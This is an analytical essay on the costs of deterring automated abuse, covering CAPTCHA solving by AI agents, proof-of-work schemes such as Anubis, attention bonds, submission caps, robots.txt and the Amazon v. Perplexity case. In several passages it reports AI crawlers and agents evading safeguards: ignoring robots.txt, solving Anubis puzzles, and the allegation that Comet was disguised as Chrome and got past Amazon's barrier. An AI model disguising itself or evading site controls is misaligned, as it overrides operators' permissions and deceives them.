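Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe the cost of solving the easy types as "human-like", but this depends on which price they use for human solvers. They quote 0.5 to 2 cents per test, or $5 to $20 per thousand, which matches the five more expensive services in Motoyama and colleagues' sample. The other three charged $1 or $2 per thousand, and the more recent range is $1 to $4. Ten cents per success, an upper limit, would be $100 per thousand. Even if the actual cost was lower, someone who needed a million answers in 2025 would probably still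 have hired people. An agent claiming a $300 refund for its user needs only one answer, so ten cents hardly matters.

### Clutter, behaviour and newer models

Agents also have to find the test on a real page and operate it. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by giving eight models ten types of interactive test under four conditions. The first was a clean page where only the final answer counted. The others surrounded the test with irrelevant or misleading content, made the test itself harder, or accepted a correct answer only if the clicks and drags leading to it were also plausible. The table gives success rates for five of the models; the other three models scored between 9 and 20 per cent on clean pages.

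| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder test | Behaviour checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok-4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The harder tests covered five of the ten types, and the behaviour checks covered eight. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 88 per cent on those eight types without the checks, so it must often have known the answer but entered it in a way that failed the check. Song and colleagues wrote the checks as simple rules for the experiment. Commercial systems use more evidence and keep the details private, so these rates may be a poor guide to how the models would do on a live site.

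The evidence on models released since then is mixed. In September 2026, *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a report about a Claude model so capable that Anthropic restricts access to it. When the model was asked to pick the shape that didn't match the others, it went over the images so many times that the test expired. A month later, *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) published the abstract of *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026), which describes a system that passed 85.4 per cent of tests across 16 types and improved with use. The system's accuracy also recovered each time a site altered its images to defeat it, which happened every month for a simulated year.

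These results are compatible because one is a single failure by a general model and the other is an average for a purpose-built system. The second matters more to Motoyama and colleagues' argument that defenders would win because a solver stopped working when the site changed its test. The purpose-built system adapted without anyone labelling new examples. However, the simulated site changed only its pictures, and a new kind of puzzle might set the system back further. General agents are likely to improve too, now that researchers are publishing training data such as *CaptchaArena* (2026), a large collection of interactive CAPTCHAs.

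### Harder tests and the people who take them

Some researchers have responded by designing tests around what models do badly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues modified a test in which GPT-5 picked the right animal more than 95 per cent of the time, asking it to click on all of the animal's visible eyes instead. Its success rate fell to zero, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 23 per cent of the time. They argue that people would find the new version easy, but they give no human pass rate alongside the models' results.

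In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested people and six models on 27 new types of puzzle they had designed. The tasks included judging shadows, counting holes and following movement. People solved 98.8 per cent of the puzzles, in an average of 31 seconds. The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9 per cent, although it had solved every example of an older test that involved picking animals.

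The gap is partly due to how Liu and colleagues chose the puzzles. They kept a type of puzzle only if Gemini 3 Flash passed less than 30 per cent of a trial set and people passed more than 90 per cent. This selection can't fully explain the gap, because models from other companies failed too. But puzzles chosen because they were hard for the models of early 2026 may not be hard for later ones.

Liu and colleagues also say that attacks on their tests would be financially ruinous at any budget, citing GPT-5.2's bill of $3,122. But in their own results, Gemini 3 Flash passed 3.2 per cent of the 519 puzzles for a total of $6.50, or about 40 cents per success. That is far too much for a spammer, but a concert ticket reseller could easily afford it.

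Hired workers also limit what any redesign can achieve, because they can pass any test that nearly everyone can pass. In December 2009 Microsoft began using a test that asked people to find the cats among pictures of cats and dogs. Five weeks later a solving service offered answers at $4 per thousand, twice its normal price. Its workers took a median of 39 seconds per test and got fewer than half right. If a 31-second puzzle also doubled today's price, an answer would still cost less than a cent.

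A spammer can buy a CAPTCHA answer for 0.1 to 0.4 cents, which is less than the value of the time a customer spends solving one. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA in real use, found that the checkbox took people an average of 1.85 seconds and the picture test 10.3 seconds. If we value a customer's time at $15 an hour, that time is worth 0.8 cents for the checkbox, 4.3 cents for the picture test and 12.9 cents for a 31-second puzzle. A site that shows the 31-second puzzle to 10,000 customers uses up 86 hours of their time, and about 120 of them fail even at Liu and colleagues' high pass rate.

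The burden is heavier for some disabled people. Many of the new puzzles depend on seeing depth or motion, so blind visitors can't do them, and puzzles that require precise clicks are hard for anyone whose hands shake. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may affect disabled users disproportionately, and suggest alternatives that use other senses and difficulty that adapts to the user. But bots can request a spoken alternative too, so it must also be hard for software to solve. A blind person might also use an agent to operate websites that are hard to use with a screen reader, and a test that stops agents would lock out that person along with the spammers.

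### How reCAPTCHA and Turnstile treat an agent

Invisible tests such as reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile take less of people's time, but they were built to distinguish people from bots, and that is no longer enough. An agent buying a television for a customer is a bot, so an accurate test would group it with scrapers, and a site that rejected everything in that group would lose the sale.

The score may depend on where the agent runs. Plesner and colleagues found evidence that reCAPTCHA v2 relied heavily on cookies and browsing history. An agent in its user's own browser has that person's history, while one that starts with a fresh browser in a data centre has none. A site could therefore treat two equally honest agents on the same errand differently. To treat them consistently, it would need to know who operates each agent and whom the agent is acting for, which neither a puzzle nor a bot score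 can establish.

### What a small charge can still do

Even a CAPTCHA that anyone can pay to pass stops some abuse. Stefan Savage, one of Motoyama's co-authors, commented on the Krebs article that CAPTCHAs are best seen as a filter that raises the cost of each transaction. In the profit condition, a CAPTCHA adds about a tenth of a cent to c, which matters only when an attempt is worth very little.

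If one in 5,000 stolen passwords opens an account worth $2, each try is worth 0.04 cents on average, so a CAPTCHA that costs 0.1 cents to pass makes the attack unprofitable. For a ticket reseller who succeeds once in ten attempts and makes $50 per success, each attempt is worth $5 on average, so even a CAPTCHA that costs 10 cents to pass would make no difference.

CAPTCHAs work best in combination with other checks. The Storm botnet's pharmacy spam took in $7.86 per million messages. At that rate, a spammer who pays 0.1 cents to get past the CAPTCHA on a new webmail account has to send about 127 messages to recover the money, and makes a loss if the mail service closes the account after 100. The true break-even point is probably lower, because messages from webmail accounts get through filters more often than Storm's did. Motoyama and colleagues recommended keeping more expensive checks,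 such as a code sent by text message, for accounts that pass the break-even point, so that most honest users never see them. Google was already asking for such codes when it saw signs of bulk registration. Gmail accounts, which had sold for $8 per thousand on the black market, became hard to find at any price.

Better software would reduce the cost of each answer. At 0.01 cents, the spammer would break even after 13 messages, and the mail service would have to detect the abuse ten times sooner to have the same effect.

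## Making each attempt cost something: computation, fees and caps

A CAPTCHA answer costs a spammer a tenth of a cent or more, but the test also takes up customers' time. Years before CAPTCHAs existed, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making the sender's computer do the work instead, after one of them came back from a short holiday to 241 messages. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) rejected ordinary fees because a note between friends should not cost as much as a postage stamp. They wanted each message to require enough computation to stop someone from sending thousands, but so little that someone writing a few would hardly notice.

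### How a computer pays for a message

In their scheme, the computers at both ends do the work:

1. The sender's program combines the message, the recipient's address and the time, and runs them through a hash function, which turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation.
2. It solves a puzzle based on that number, which might take ten seconds.
3. It sends the answer along with the message.
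4. The recipient's program checks the answer in about a hundredth of a second, and discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is out of date.

A spammer with a million addresses has to solve a million puzzles, because each answer is valid for only one recipient. One suggested puzzle was to find a square root in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number. If the prime is 23 and the puzzle is 13, the answer is 6, because 6 × 6 = 36, which leaves 13 when divided by 23. For a prime about 300 digits long, finding the answer takes roughly a thousand multiplications, while checking it takes one.

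Dwork and Naor also let recipients list friends whose mail was exempt from the computation, and let a central authority with a secret shortcut for it send wanted bulk mail for a fee.

Adam Back proposed a version without a central authority in 1997, before he knew of their paper. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes how the sender's program makes a "stamp". It writes a line containing the recipient's address, the date, a random starting value and a counter, then hashes the line. If the result, written in binary, doesn't begin with k zeros, the program changes the counter and tries again. Each try succeeds with probability 1/2^k, so a stamp takes 2^k tries on average, or about a million when k = 20. Each extra zero doubles the average, and about one stamp in 20 takes more than three times as many tries as the average. The recipient needs only one hash to check a stamp. The recipient's program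 keeps a list of used stamps to prevent reuse, and the date lets it delete old entries.

### What hijacked computers do to the price

If a computer must spend ten seconds solving a puzzle for each message, it can send at most 8,640 messages a day. But a botnet of 100,000 infected computers could still send 864 million. At the Storm botnet's rate of $7.86 in sales per million messages, those messages would bring in about $6,800 a day, and the owners of the infected computers would pay for the electricity.

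The puzzle would still have reduced the traffic from hijacked machines. At one large British internet provider, they sent an average of 21,000 messages a day in 2004, so a limit of 8,640 would have cut their output by about 60 per cent. A longer puzzle would have cut it further. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated how long it would have to be, first for a spammer who buys computers and then for one who hijacks them.

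Buying a computer and paying for its electricity and connection cost at most $1 a day, and a professional spammer would want another $1 a day in profit. Advertisers had once paid 0.1 cents per message, and might again if puzzles made spam scarce. At that price, a computer would have to send 2,000 messages a day to earn $2, so each puzzle must take at least 43 seconds to deter the spammer. For the second case, Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million computers and that the goal was to limit spam to one message for every hundred legitimate ones.

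| Spammer's computers | Most messages each may send per day | Length of puzzle | Limit compared with average legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought | 2,000 | 43 seconds | 33 times, or 8 times if the spammer's machines are four times as fast |
| Hijacked | 250 | 346 seconds | 4 times |

The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, but in the British provider's records for about 50,000 customers, 1.56 per cent sent more than four times the average in a day. A limit of 250 a day is also only about 11 an hour, which would have inconvenienced 13 per cent of customers. That figure slightly overstates the problem, because e-mail can wait. If someone wrote 20 messages in an hour, the last would leave about two hours after the computer started on the first. Still, few people would accept that delay to get rid of spam that a filter could catch.

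Even a 346-second puzzle would not have made spam from hijacked computers unprofitable. It would limit each computer to about 250 messages a day, which would bring in about 0.2 cents at Storm's revenue per message. Levchenko and colleagues found infected computers in Asia on sale for 0.5 to 1 cent each, so a buyer would recover the price within about five days. Spammers would still have a reason to buy more machines.

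### Charging some senders more than others

Several people replied that the amount of work need not be the same for everyone. Adam Back explained in a 2004 reply that he was using Hashcash to reduce false positives. A filter would count a stamp in a message's favour, but nobody would have to use one. He also pointed to CAMRAM, a system that would require work only for a first contact. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, answered that he and Clayton had meant to test proof of work by itself, and that such additions might change the calculations but brought complications. The revised paper therefore rejects only a simple scheme in which every message carries a proof, whereas the first version had concluded that proof of work would not solve the spam problem.

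Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring computation only for messages that a filter suspected were spam. Debin Liu (2007), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, simulated a scheme that instead set the difficulty of the puzzle by the sender's record. New senders and recent spammers solved hard puzzles, and everyone else solved easy ones. With a detector that caught 99 per cent of spam and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of legitimate mail, each spam message took an average of 349 seconds of computation to send, and each legitimate message took 52 seconds.

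That meets Laurie and Clayton's target for spammers, but someone who sends 75 messages a day would still need more than an hour of computing at 52 seconds each. The result also depends heavily on the detector's accuracy. A mail service that can recognise 99 per cent of spam can filter it out without requiring anyone to solve a puzzle.

No scheme became common enough for senders to need it, either. Clayton recalled in 2018, in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, that Bill Gates had expected Microsoft's version, Penny Black, to help solve the spam problem within months. But it relied on a central server to issue and check tickets, and Liu notes that this could have shown Microsoft who was writing to whom. Accounts differ on whether hijacked computers changed Dwork's mind about proof of work. A writer for CircleID reports that she agreed they made it unusable, while Clayton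 remembered her as positive about it in 2004.

### Anubis and the AI crawlers

In January 2025 the programmer Xe Iaso, whose code server was overloaded by AI scrapers, revived the idea as a way to protect websites. Iaso's free program, Anubis, makes a new visitor's browser solve a puzzle like Hashcash's before it can load the site. 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* reported nearly 200,000 downloads within months. Users included UNESCO and two large free-software projects, GNOME and FFmpeg.

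Iaso's announcement, *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, describes how the tool works. The site sends the browser a challenge based on the time and details of the visitor's request. A script in the browser tries numbers until the hash of the challenge and the number begins with enough zeros. The site then returns a signed cookie that lets the browser in. By default, the puzzle takes about 65,536 tries and the cookie lasts a week.

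That is very little work for a computer. Ormandy, in *Anubis* (2025), found that a free cloud machine could make about two million tries a second, enough to solve 32 puzzles each second. He used the 11,508 people who had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub as a rough count of the websites using it. At that rate, the machine could get a week's access to all of them in six minutes. A crawler that constantly changed its address and threw away its cookies could lose that advantage, but the same machine could solve even a million separate puzzles in less than nine hours.

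Making the puzzles harder hurts people before it hurts crawlers. Each step on Anubis's difficulty scale multiplies the work a visitor's computer must do by 16. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of the site that hosts the Linux kernel's code, found evidence that bots were solving puzzles one step above the default. At the next step, only extremely patient people could use the site. Someone replying to Ryabitsev-Prime's post said a laptop had once taken more than three minutes to get in.

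Yet Anubis did reduce the load on many servers. Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, was using it "with quite some success" that November, while acknowledging that the puzzles took little computation to solve. It worked most likely because many crawlers didn't run scripts at all. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested Anubis with three simple download tools, three programs that automate a real browser, and six AI agents in various configurations. Anubis stopped only the download tools, and these may have failed partly because they gave their real names, which Anubis checks before it sets a puzzle.

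The main burden on a crawler's operator is therefore running a browser, or writing software that solves the puzzle without one. Doing so becomes more worthwhile as more sites adopt Anubis. By August 2025, *Anubis for Debian Server?* (Andy, 2025) was relaying news that scrapers had learned to solve it. SourceHut, a code-hosting service, had tried Anubis but chosen a tool that doesn't require scripts. GNOME kept Anubis but added a commercial service, according to Phoronix's *GNOME Infrastructure Now Battling Bots & AI Scrapers Using Fastly*. Anubis was still helping Brucker's servers three months after the August news, so not every crawler had adapted.

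Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, tried to set a price that AI agents could not avoid. They generated word puzzles that take several steps of reasoning, so an agent must pay to run its model long enough to solve them. Solving the puzzles cost up to 9.2 times as much as generating them, a much smaller ratio than in Anubis, where the visitor computes tens of thousands of hashes for each one the site computes. The puzzles were also harder for people than for agents. An agent solved a full set in two to five minutes, while human participants spent 11 minutes and solved only some of them. Such puzzles might suit an interface built only for agents, but they would make an ordinary website nearly unusable for people. They would also cost a customer's agent as much as they cost a scraper.

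### Postage and attention bonds

Money, unlike computing time, can be returned to the sender. In *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (2004), Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash used this difference to propose an "attention bond", a small sum that a stranger must put up before writing to you. You set the amount, and after reading the message you either take the money or let the sender have it back. People you already know pay nothing.

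If recipients keep a bond of B with probability q, a message costs its sender q × B on average. With a 5-cent bond, a pill seller would lose $45,000 per million messages if 90 per cent of recipients kept the money, thousands of times what Storm earned from the same number. A conference organiser who writes to the right people and loses one bond in 50 would pay a tenth of a cent per message. Under ordinary postage, both would pay the same rate. Loder and his co-authors argued that bonds could do better than even a perfect filter, because the sender often knows something about a message's value that the recipient can't tell before reading it, and can show this by putting money at risk.

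E-mail never adopted bonds. A recipient who demanded one in 2004 would have lost mail from almost everybody, because mail programs had no way to pay. Nobody had reason to add payments to those programs, because so few recipients demanded bonds. A card payment of 5 cents would have cost more than 5 cents to process. Recipients could have made money by luring people into writing to them. Spammers could have used infected computers to spend the owners' money, which is worse than using their processors. Better filters were probably the main reason bonds weren't adopted, because they gave people most of the benefit without anyone having to solve these problems.

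A simpler kind of postage reached the market in 2006, when AOL began to accept a service from a company called Goodmail that charged bulk senders between a quarter of a cent and a cent per message to get past the filters. Campaigners called it an e-mail tax and worried that AOL would let free delivery deteriorate. Goodmail closed in 2011. The fee could not deter spammers because it was optional and they didn't pay it.

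Refundable charges have worked better where one company runs the whole service. LinkedIn sells paying members a limited number of messages to strangers and returns the credit if the recipient replies within 90 days. It already has the members' payment details and controls both ends of the conversation. A similar rule could help with AI agents that each write to a few likely customers, because users would have a reason to tell their agents to choose recipients carefully.

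### When writing stops being work

Government offices, employers and journals rarely charged for submissions because the effort of writing one already limited how many they received, and sometimes showed that the writer was serious. Automated submissions had begun to overwhelm this arrangement before current AI models existed.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General's *Fake Comments* (2021) concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies spent $4.2 million to produce 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, or about 50 cents each. It hired firms to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but most of the firms made up the supporters'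 consent. A 19-year-old college student who opposed repeal used software to submit 7.7 million comments under made-up names.

The fake comments probably had little effect on the decision, because US agencies must weigh the arguments in comments rather than count them. But they made the docket useless as a measure of public opinion and buried the comments from real people. Many were easy to spot afterwards because they repeated the same text or swapped in synonyms in a pattern. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, avoided such repetition by using a language model to write 1,001 different comments on a health-insurance proposal in Idaho. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) reports that they made up more than half of all the comments the government received, and that people who tried to tell them from human ones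 did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency which comments were his. Distinct arguments could also burden an agency more than copies do, because it has to respond to significant points.

When AI makes job applications easier to write, it can change who gets hired. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), by Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, used data from Freelancer.com, where people apply for short jobs with a price and a written pitch. They used a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job, then compared hiring before and after AI writing tools appeared. Employers were willing to pay noticeably more for a worker with a tailored application before the tools appeared, but not afterwards.

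Galdin and Silbert then fitted an economic model in which able workers gain more from putting effort into an application, so a good letter is evidence of ability. They used it to simulate a market in which letters reveal nothing. In this simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability won jobs 19 per cent less often, and those in the bottom fifth won them 14 per cent more often. But real employers can look for other evidence. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), a separate study of the same site, found that employers began to rely more on workers' past reviews. Reviews restore some of the lost information, but relying on them puts new workers, who have none, at a disadvantage.

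The curl project had a similar problem with reports of security flaws. Volunteers maintain most of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, and from 2019 the project paid rewards for finding genuine flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. The share of reports that proved correct had fallen from more than 15 per cent in earlier years to less than 5 per cent in 2025. At that rate, the team spent more than 28 person-hours on false reports for each real flaw.

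Stenberg had considered a fee that the project would refund for a proper report, effectively an attention bond. He thought it hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone, and curl had no means to collect it. Instead, curl stopped paying rewards in January 2026, which lowered v in the profit condition rather than raising c. A few months later Stenberg said the worthless reports had largely gone. Better AI tools may explain the improvement as much as the end of the rewards does. But he also said that good reports, mostly written with AI, were arriving faster than ever and taking up hours of his day, so a team of volunteers can have too many reports even when the reports are right.

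STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its submission rules in advance because it expected problems. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited each author to five submissions, published the submissions with their authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work. The public list in November 2026 had 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 before.

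The cap could not have prevented that increase. A thousand people writing in groups of three could submit about 1,665 papers without anyone exceeding five. There might have been more papers without the rules, and many of the extra ones may be good. The video tests understanding better than the paper does, though an author can read out a script that AI wrote. Publishing names may deter more people, because colleagues can see who submitted nonsense.

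### Fees, deposits, caps and demonstrations

A simplified bug bounty shows how the remedies differ. Suppose that a genuine report earns $500, that a careless person who forwards whatever an AI model produces is right 1 per cent of the time, and that a serious amateur is right 20 per cent of the time. The table ignores the time each person spends.

| Rule | Careless sender's average result | Serious amateur's average result | Whom it may exclude |
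|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | Gains $5 per report | Gains $100 per report | Nobody, until the readers give up |
| $20 fee | Loses $15 per report | Gains $80 per report | Volunteers who want no reward, and people who can't pay |
| $20 deposit, lost if the report is baseless | Loses $14.80 per report | Gains $100 per report if the mistakes are reasonable ones | People who can't spare $20 for a while |
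| Cap of five reports a year | Gains $25 a year per account | Gains up to $500 a year | Experts who find more than five flaws |

The deposit looks best in this example, but someone has to decide which mistakes are reasonable. A company that keeps the money has a reason to be strict, and honest people may not risk $20 on its judgement. A fee avoids that decision. The artificial-intelligence conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026 charged $100 per paper but waived the fee if none of the paper's authors appeared on another submission. A large laboratory could still easily afford to submit twenty papers.

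Recipients could also demand something that is hard to fake and easy to check, as Hashcash does. A bug reporter could supply a small program that makes curl crash, and curl could run it in isolation before anybody read the report. An AI model might write the program, but that doesn't matter if the crash is real. This requirement would exclude people who notice a flaw but can't demonstrate it, and would miss flaws that cause no crash. Mathematicians can similarly submit a proof that a computer checks, so that referees don't have to look for errors, though they still have to decide whether the theorem is interesting. Employers have no comparable test for cover letters.

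Fees also work less well when the reward is large. If a research grant is worth $1 million, an application with one chance in a thousand is worth $1,000, and a fee high enough to deter it would shut out many young scientists. The US National Institutes of Health uses a cap instead. Since September 2025 it has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead scientist, after finding that one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. It can enforce the limit because scientists apply through universities that know who they are. A limit on bug reports to curl is harder to enforce because anyone with an e-mail address can send them, so a careless sender who reached the limit could open another account.

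## Rules for crawlers and agents: requests, blocking, payment and law

A cap on submissions is useless to someone who can't enforce it, yet for three decades websites have managed crawlers with rules they had no way to enforce. Since 1994, sites have published a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. With these two lines, a site asks OpenAI's training crawler to stay away completely:

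```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the bot, and the slash in the second stands for every page. A site can write separate rules for other bots, close only some directories, or ask a crawler to wait between requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published the format as RFC 9309 in 2022. The standard states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", so a crawler that ignores them still gets the page.

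Search engines mostly obeyed sites' requests because they and the sites needed each other. A search engine copied a site's pages and sent readers back, and the site sold those readers something or showed them advertisements. Search engines also lost little by obeying, since most sites wanted most of their pages to appear in search results.

AI training offers sites much less, because a model can learn from an article and later answer questions about its subject without sending anyone to the publisher. Cloudflare found that in June 2025 Google requested about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI requested about 1,700 and Anthropic about 73,000. These ratios are probably too high, because people who follow a link from an app often arrive with no record of where they came from. But even if Cloudflare missed nine in ten of OpenAI's referrals, OpenAI still made about 170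 requests per visitor.

### Which sites refuse, and which bots comply

Many news sites asked AI crawlers to stay away soon after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023. *Is Misinformation More Open* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 news sites that a rating organisation considers reliable with 710 that it considers sources of misinformation. In September 2023, 23 per cent of the reliable sites asked at least one AI crawler to stay off the whole site. By May 2025 nearly 60 per cent did, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites.

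Obedient crawlers may therefore collect worse material. More than half of the reliable sites barred GPTBot, but fewer than one in twenty of the misinformation sites did. Misinformation sites made up 17 per cent of all the working sites in the sample, and at least 27 per cent of those that GPTBot could visit without breaking a rule. (This counts sites, which differ enormously in how much they publish.)

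Other researchers have tested whether bots comply with what sites ask. Kim and colleagues changed robots.txt on their own institution's websites and recorded what 130 self-declared bots did over 40 days (*Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, 2025). Bots were less likely to follow the stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues point out that some of the violations came from programs using another bot's name, and cite a different study in which the major AI crawlers generally complied. Both results could be right, because a company may run a training crawler that follows the file and a search crawler that never checks it.

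Compliance may also be getting worse. TollBit, which sells publishers a way to charge bots, reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt in about 13 per cent of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3 per cent two quarters earlier.

Makers of AI agents can argue that robots.txt was never meant for agents, since a browser doesn't check the file when a person opens a page. Perplexity, an AI search company, says in its documentation that the bot it uses to fetch pages at a user's request generally ignores robots.txt. That position is reasonable for a single page but harder to defend when one question sets off twenty requests.

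### Blocking by default

In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers by default on every new domain that joined its network. Weiss and colleagues, who work at Cloudflare, consider blocking at the network far more effective than robots.txt. The default matters because many owners never change it. Under robots.txt, every crawler was allowed in unless the owner set rules. On a new domain, Cloudflare now blocks the training crawlers it recognises even if the owner does nothing.

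*Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Cloudflare's newer default for new domains blocks bots it classifies as agents from pages that display advertisements. This suits a newspaper, which earns nothing when an agent reads a page of advertisements. It suits a shop less well if it runs a few banners but would gladly sell to the agent's user, and the owner may not realise that the setting is turning customers away.

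Blocks like these mostly stop bots that send their real names. Cloudflare's free controls fully stopped only one of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the news sites that refused AI crawlers identified them only by the name in the request, which any crawler can change.

De Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent two programs that openly identified themselves to 555 merchants' sites, and neither could read the home page at 105 of them. The rate was 29 per cent for retailers and 43 per cent for the 35 travel sites. Some of these failures may have been technical rather than deliberate blocks. Even so, a developer whose agent identifies itself may lose access to almost a fifth of such merchants, and could avoid any block based on the agent's name by letting it pass as an ordinary browser.

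### Charging crawlers

Cloudflare also lets sites charge crawlers instead of blocking them. HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use to communicate, has long included a code, 402, that means "Payment Required", but sites hardly ever used it. Cloudflare gave it a use in July 2025, when it began testing a scheme called pay per crawl:

1. The crawler requests a page.
2. Cloudflare answers with code 402 and the site's price.
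3. If the crawler's operator accepts the price, the crawler repeats the request with an offer to pay.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page, charges the operator and passes the money to the site.

The crawler must sign its requests, so that nobody else can spend its operator's money.

At one cent a page, crawling a million pages would cost $10,000. A less scrupulous operator could disguise its crawler and, if a site presented a CAPTCHA, pay 0.1 to 0.4 cents to have it solved and then fetch many pages. Charging for crawling therefore depends on operators who fear a lawsuit or want to stay on good terms with publishers.

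Weiss and colleagues argue that blocking made content scarce, which gave publishers bargaining power and led to a market. As evidence they cite more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. But some of the largest came before Cloudflare changed its default. In May 2024, for example, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The threat of copyright suits explains such a deal at least as well. Weiss and colleagues give no figures for what publishers have received. They concede that companies still negotiate most licences one at a time, and that the income is unlikely to replace what publishers are losing from referrals and advertising.

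Some publishers are getting paid. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year, or about 1 per cent of the newspaper's revenue. But an annual fee negotiated for a famous archive is poor evidence that crawler operators will pay small blogs a cent a page.

Google can largely avoid this bargaining because it uses one crawler for both search and AI. A publisher can block OpenAI's training crawler and stay in ChatGPT's search results, because OpenAI runs a separate crawler for search. Blocking Google's main crawler would remove the publisher from Google Search, which supplies about 88 per cent of referral traffic by Weiss and colleagues' count. Google lets sites refuse some uses of their pages in AI training through a separate name in robots.txt, but a publisher can't tell from a crawler's visit whether Google wants the page for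 its search results or for an AI summary that people may read instead of visiting the site. Crawlers that serve both search and AI make more than a third of the crawler requests on Cloudflare's network.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon tried requests and blocks before it went to court. In August 2025 it added six more AI crawlers to its robots.txt file, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). That had no effect on Comet, Perplexity's web browser, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop for its user. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* (2025) reports Amazon's allegation that Comet was disguised as Google Chrome. Amazon also built a technical barrier against Comet that August, but says Perplexity bypassed it within a day.

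In a letter sent on 31 October, Amazon (2025) forbade Perplexity to enter its store with "disguised or obscured" agents. Four days later Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In the complaint, Amazon called Perplexity's conduct trespass with "code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity called the legal threat bullying.

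Much of the case depended on how Comet works, and *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the court's description. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for a product, Comet's Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser then makes the request to Amazon, so on this account Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

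On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, in her view, a customer's permission was not a substitute for Amazon's. The injunction barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's password-protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. It never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold within about a week.

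On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the three judges read that word to mean a person. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They reasoned that the customer was using the tool and that the customer's browser entered Amazon's system. Perplexity had therefore probably not accessed Amazon, so the judges did not need to decide whether it had permission.

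The court also worried that if using the Assistant counted as unauthorised access, as Amazon argued, customers who used an AI browser might be committing a crime. Courts are supposed to resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

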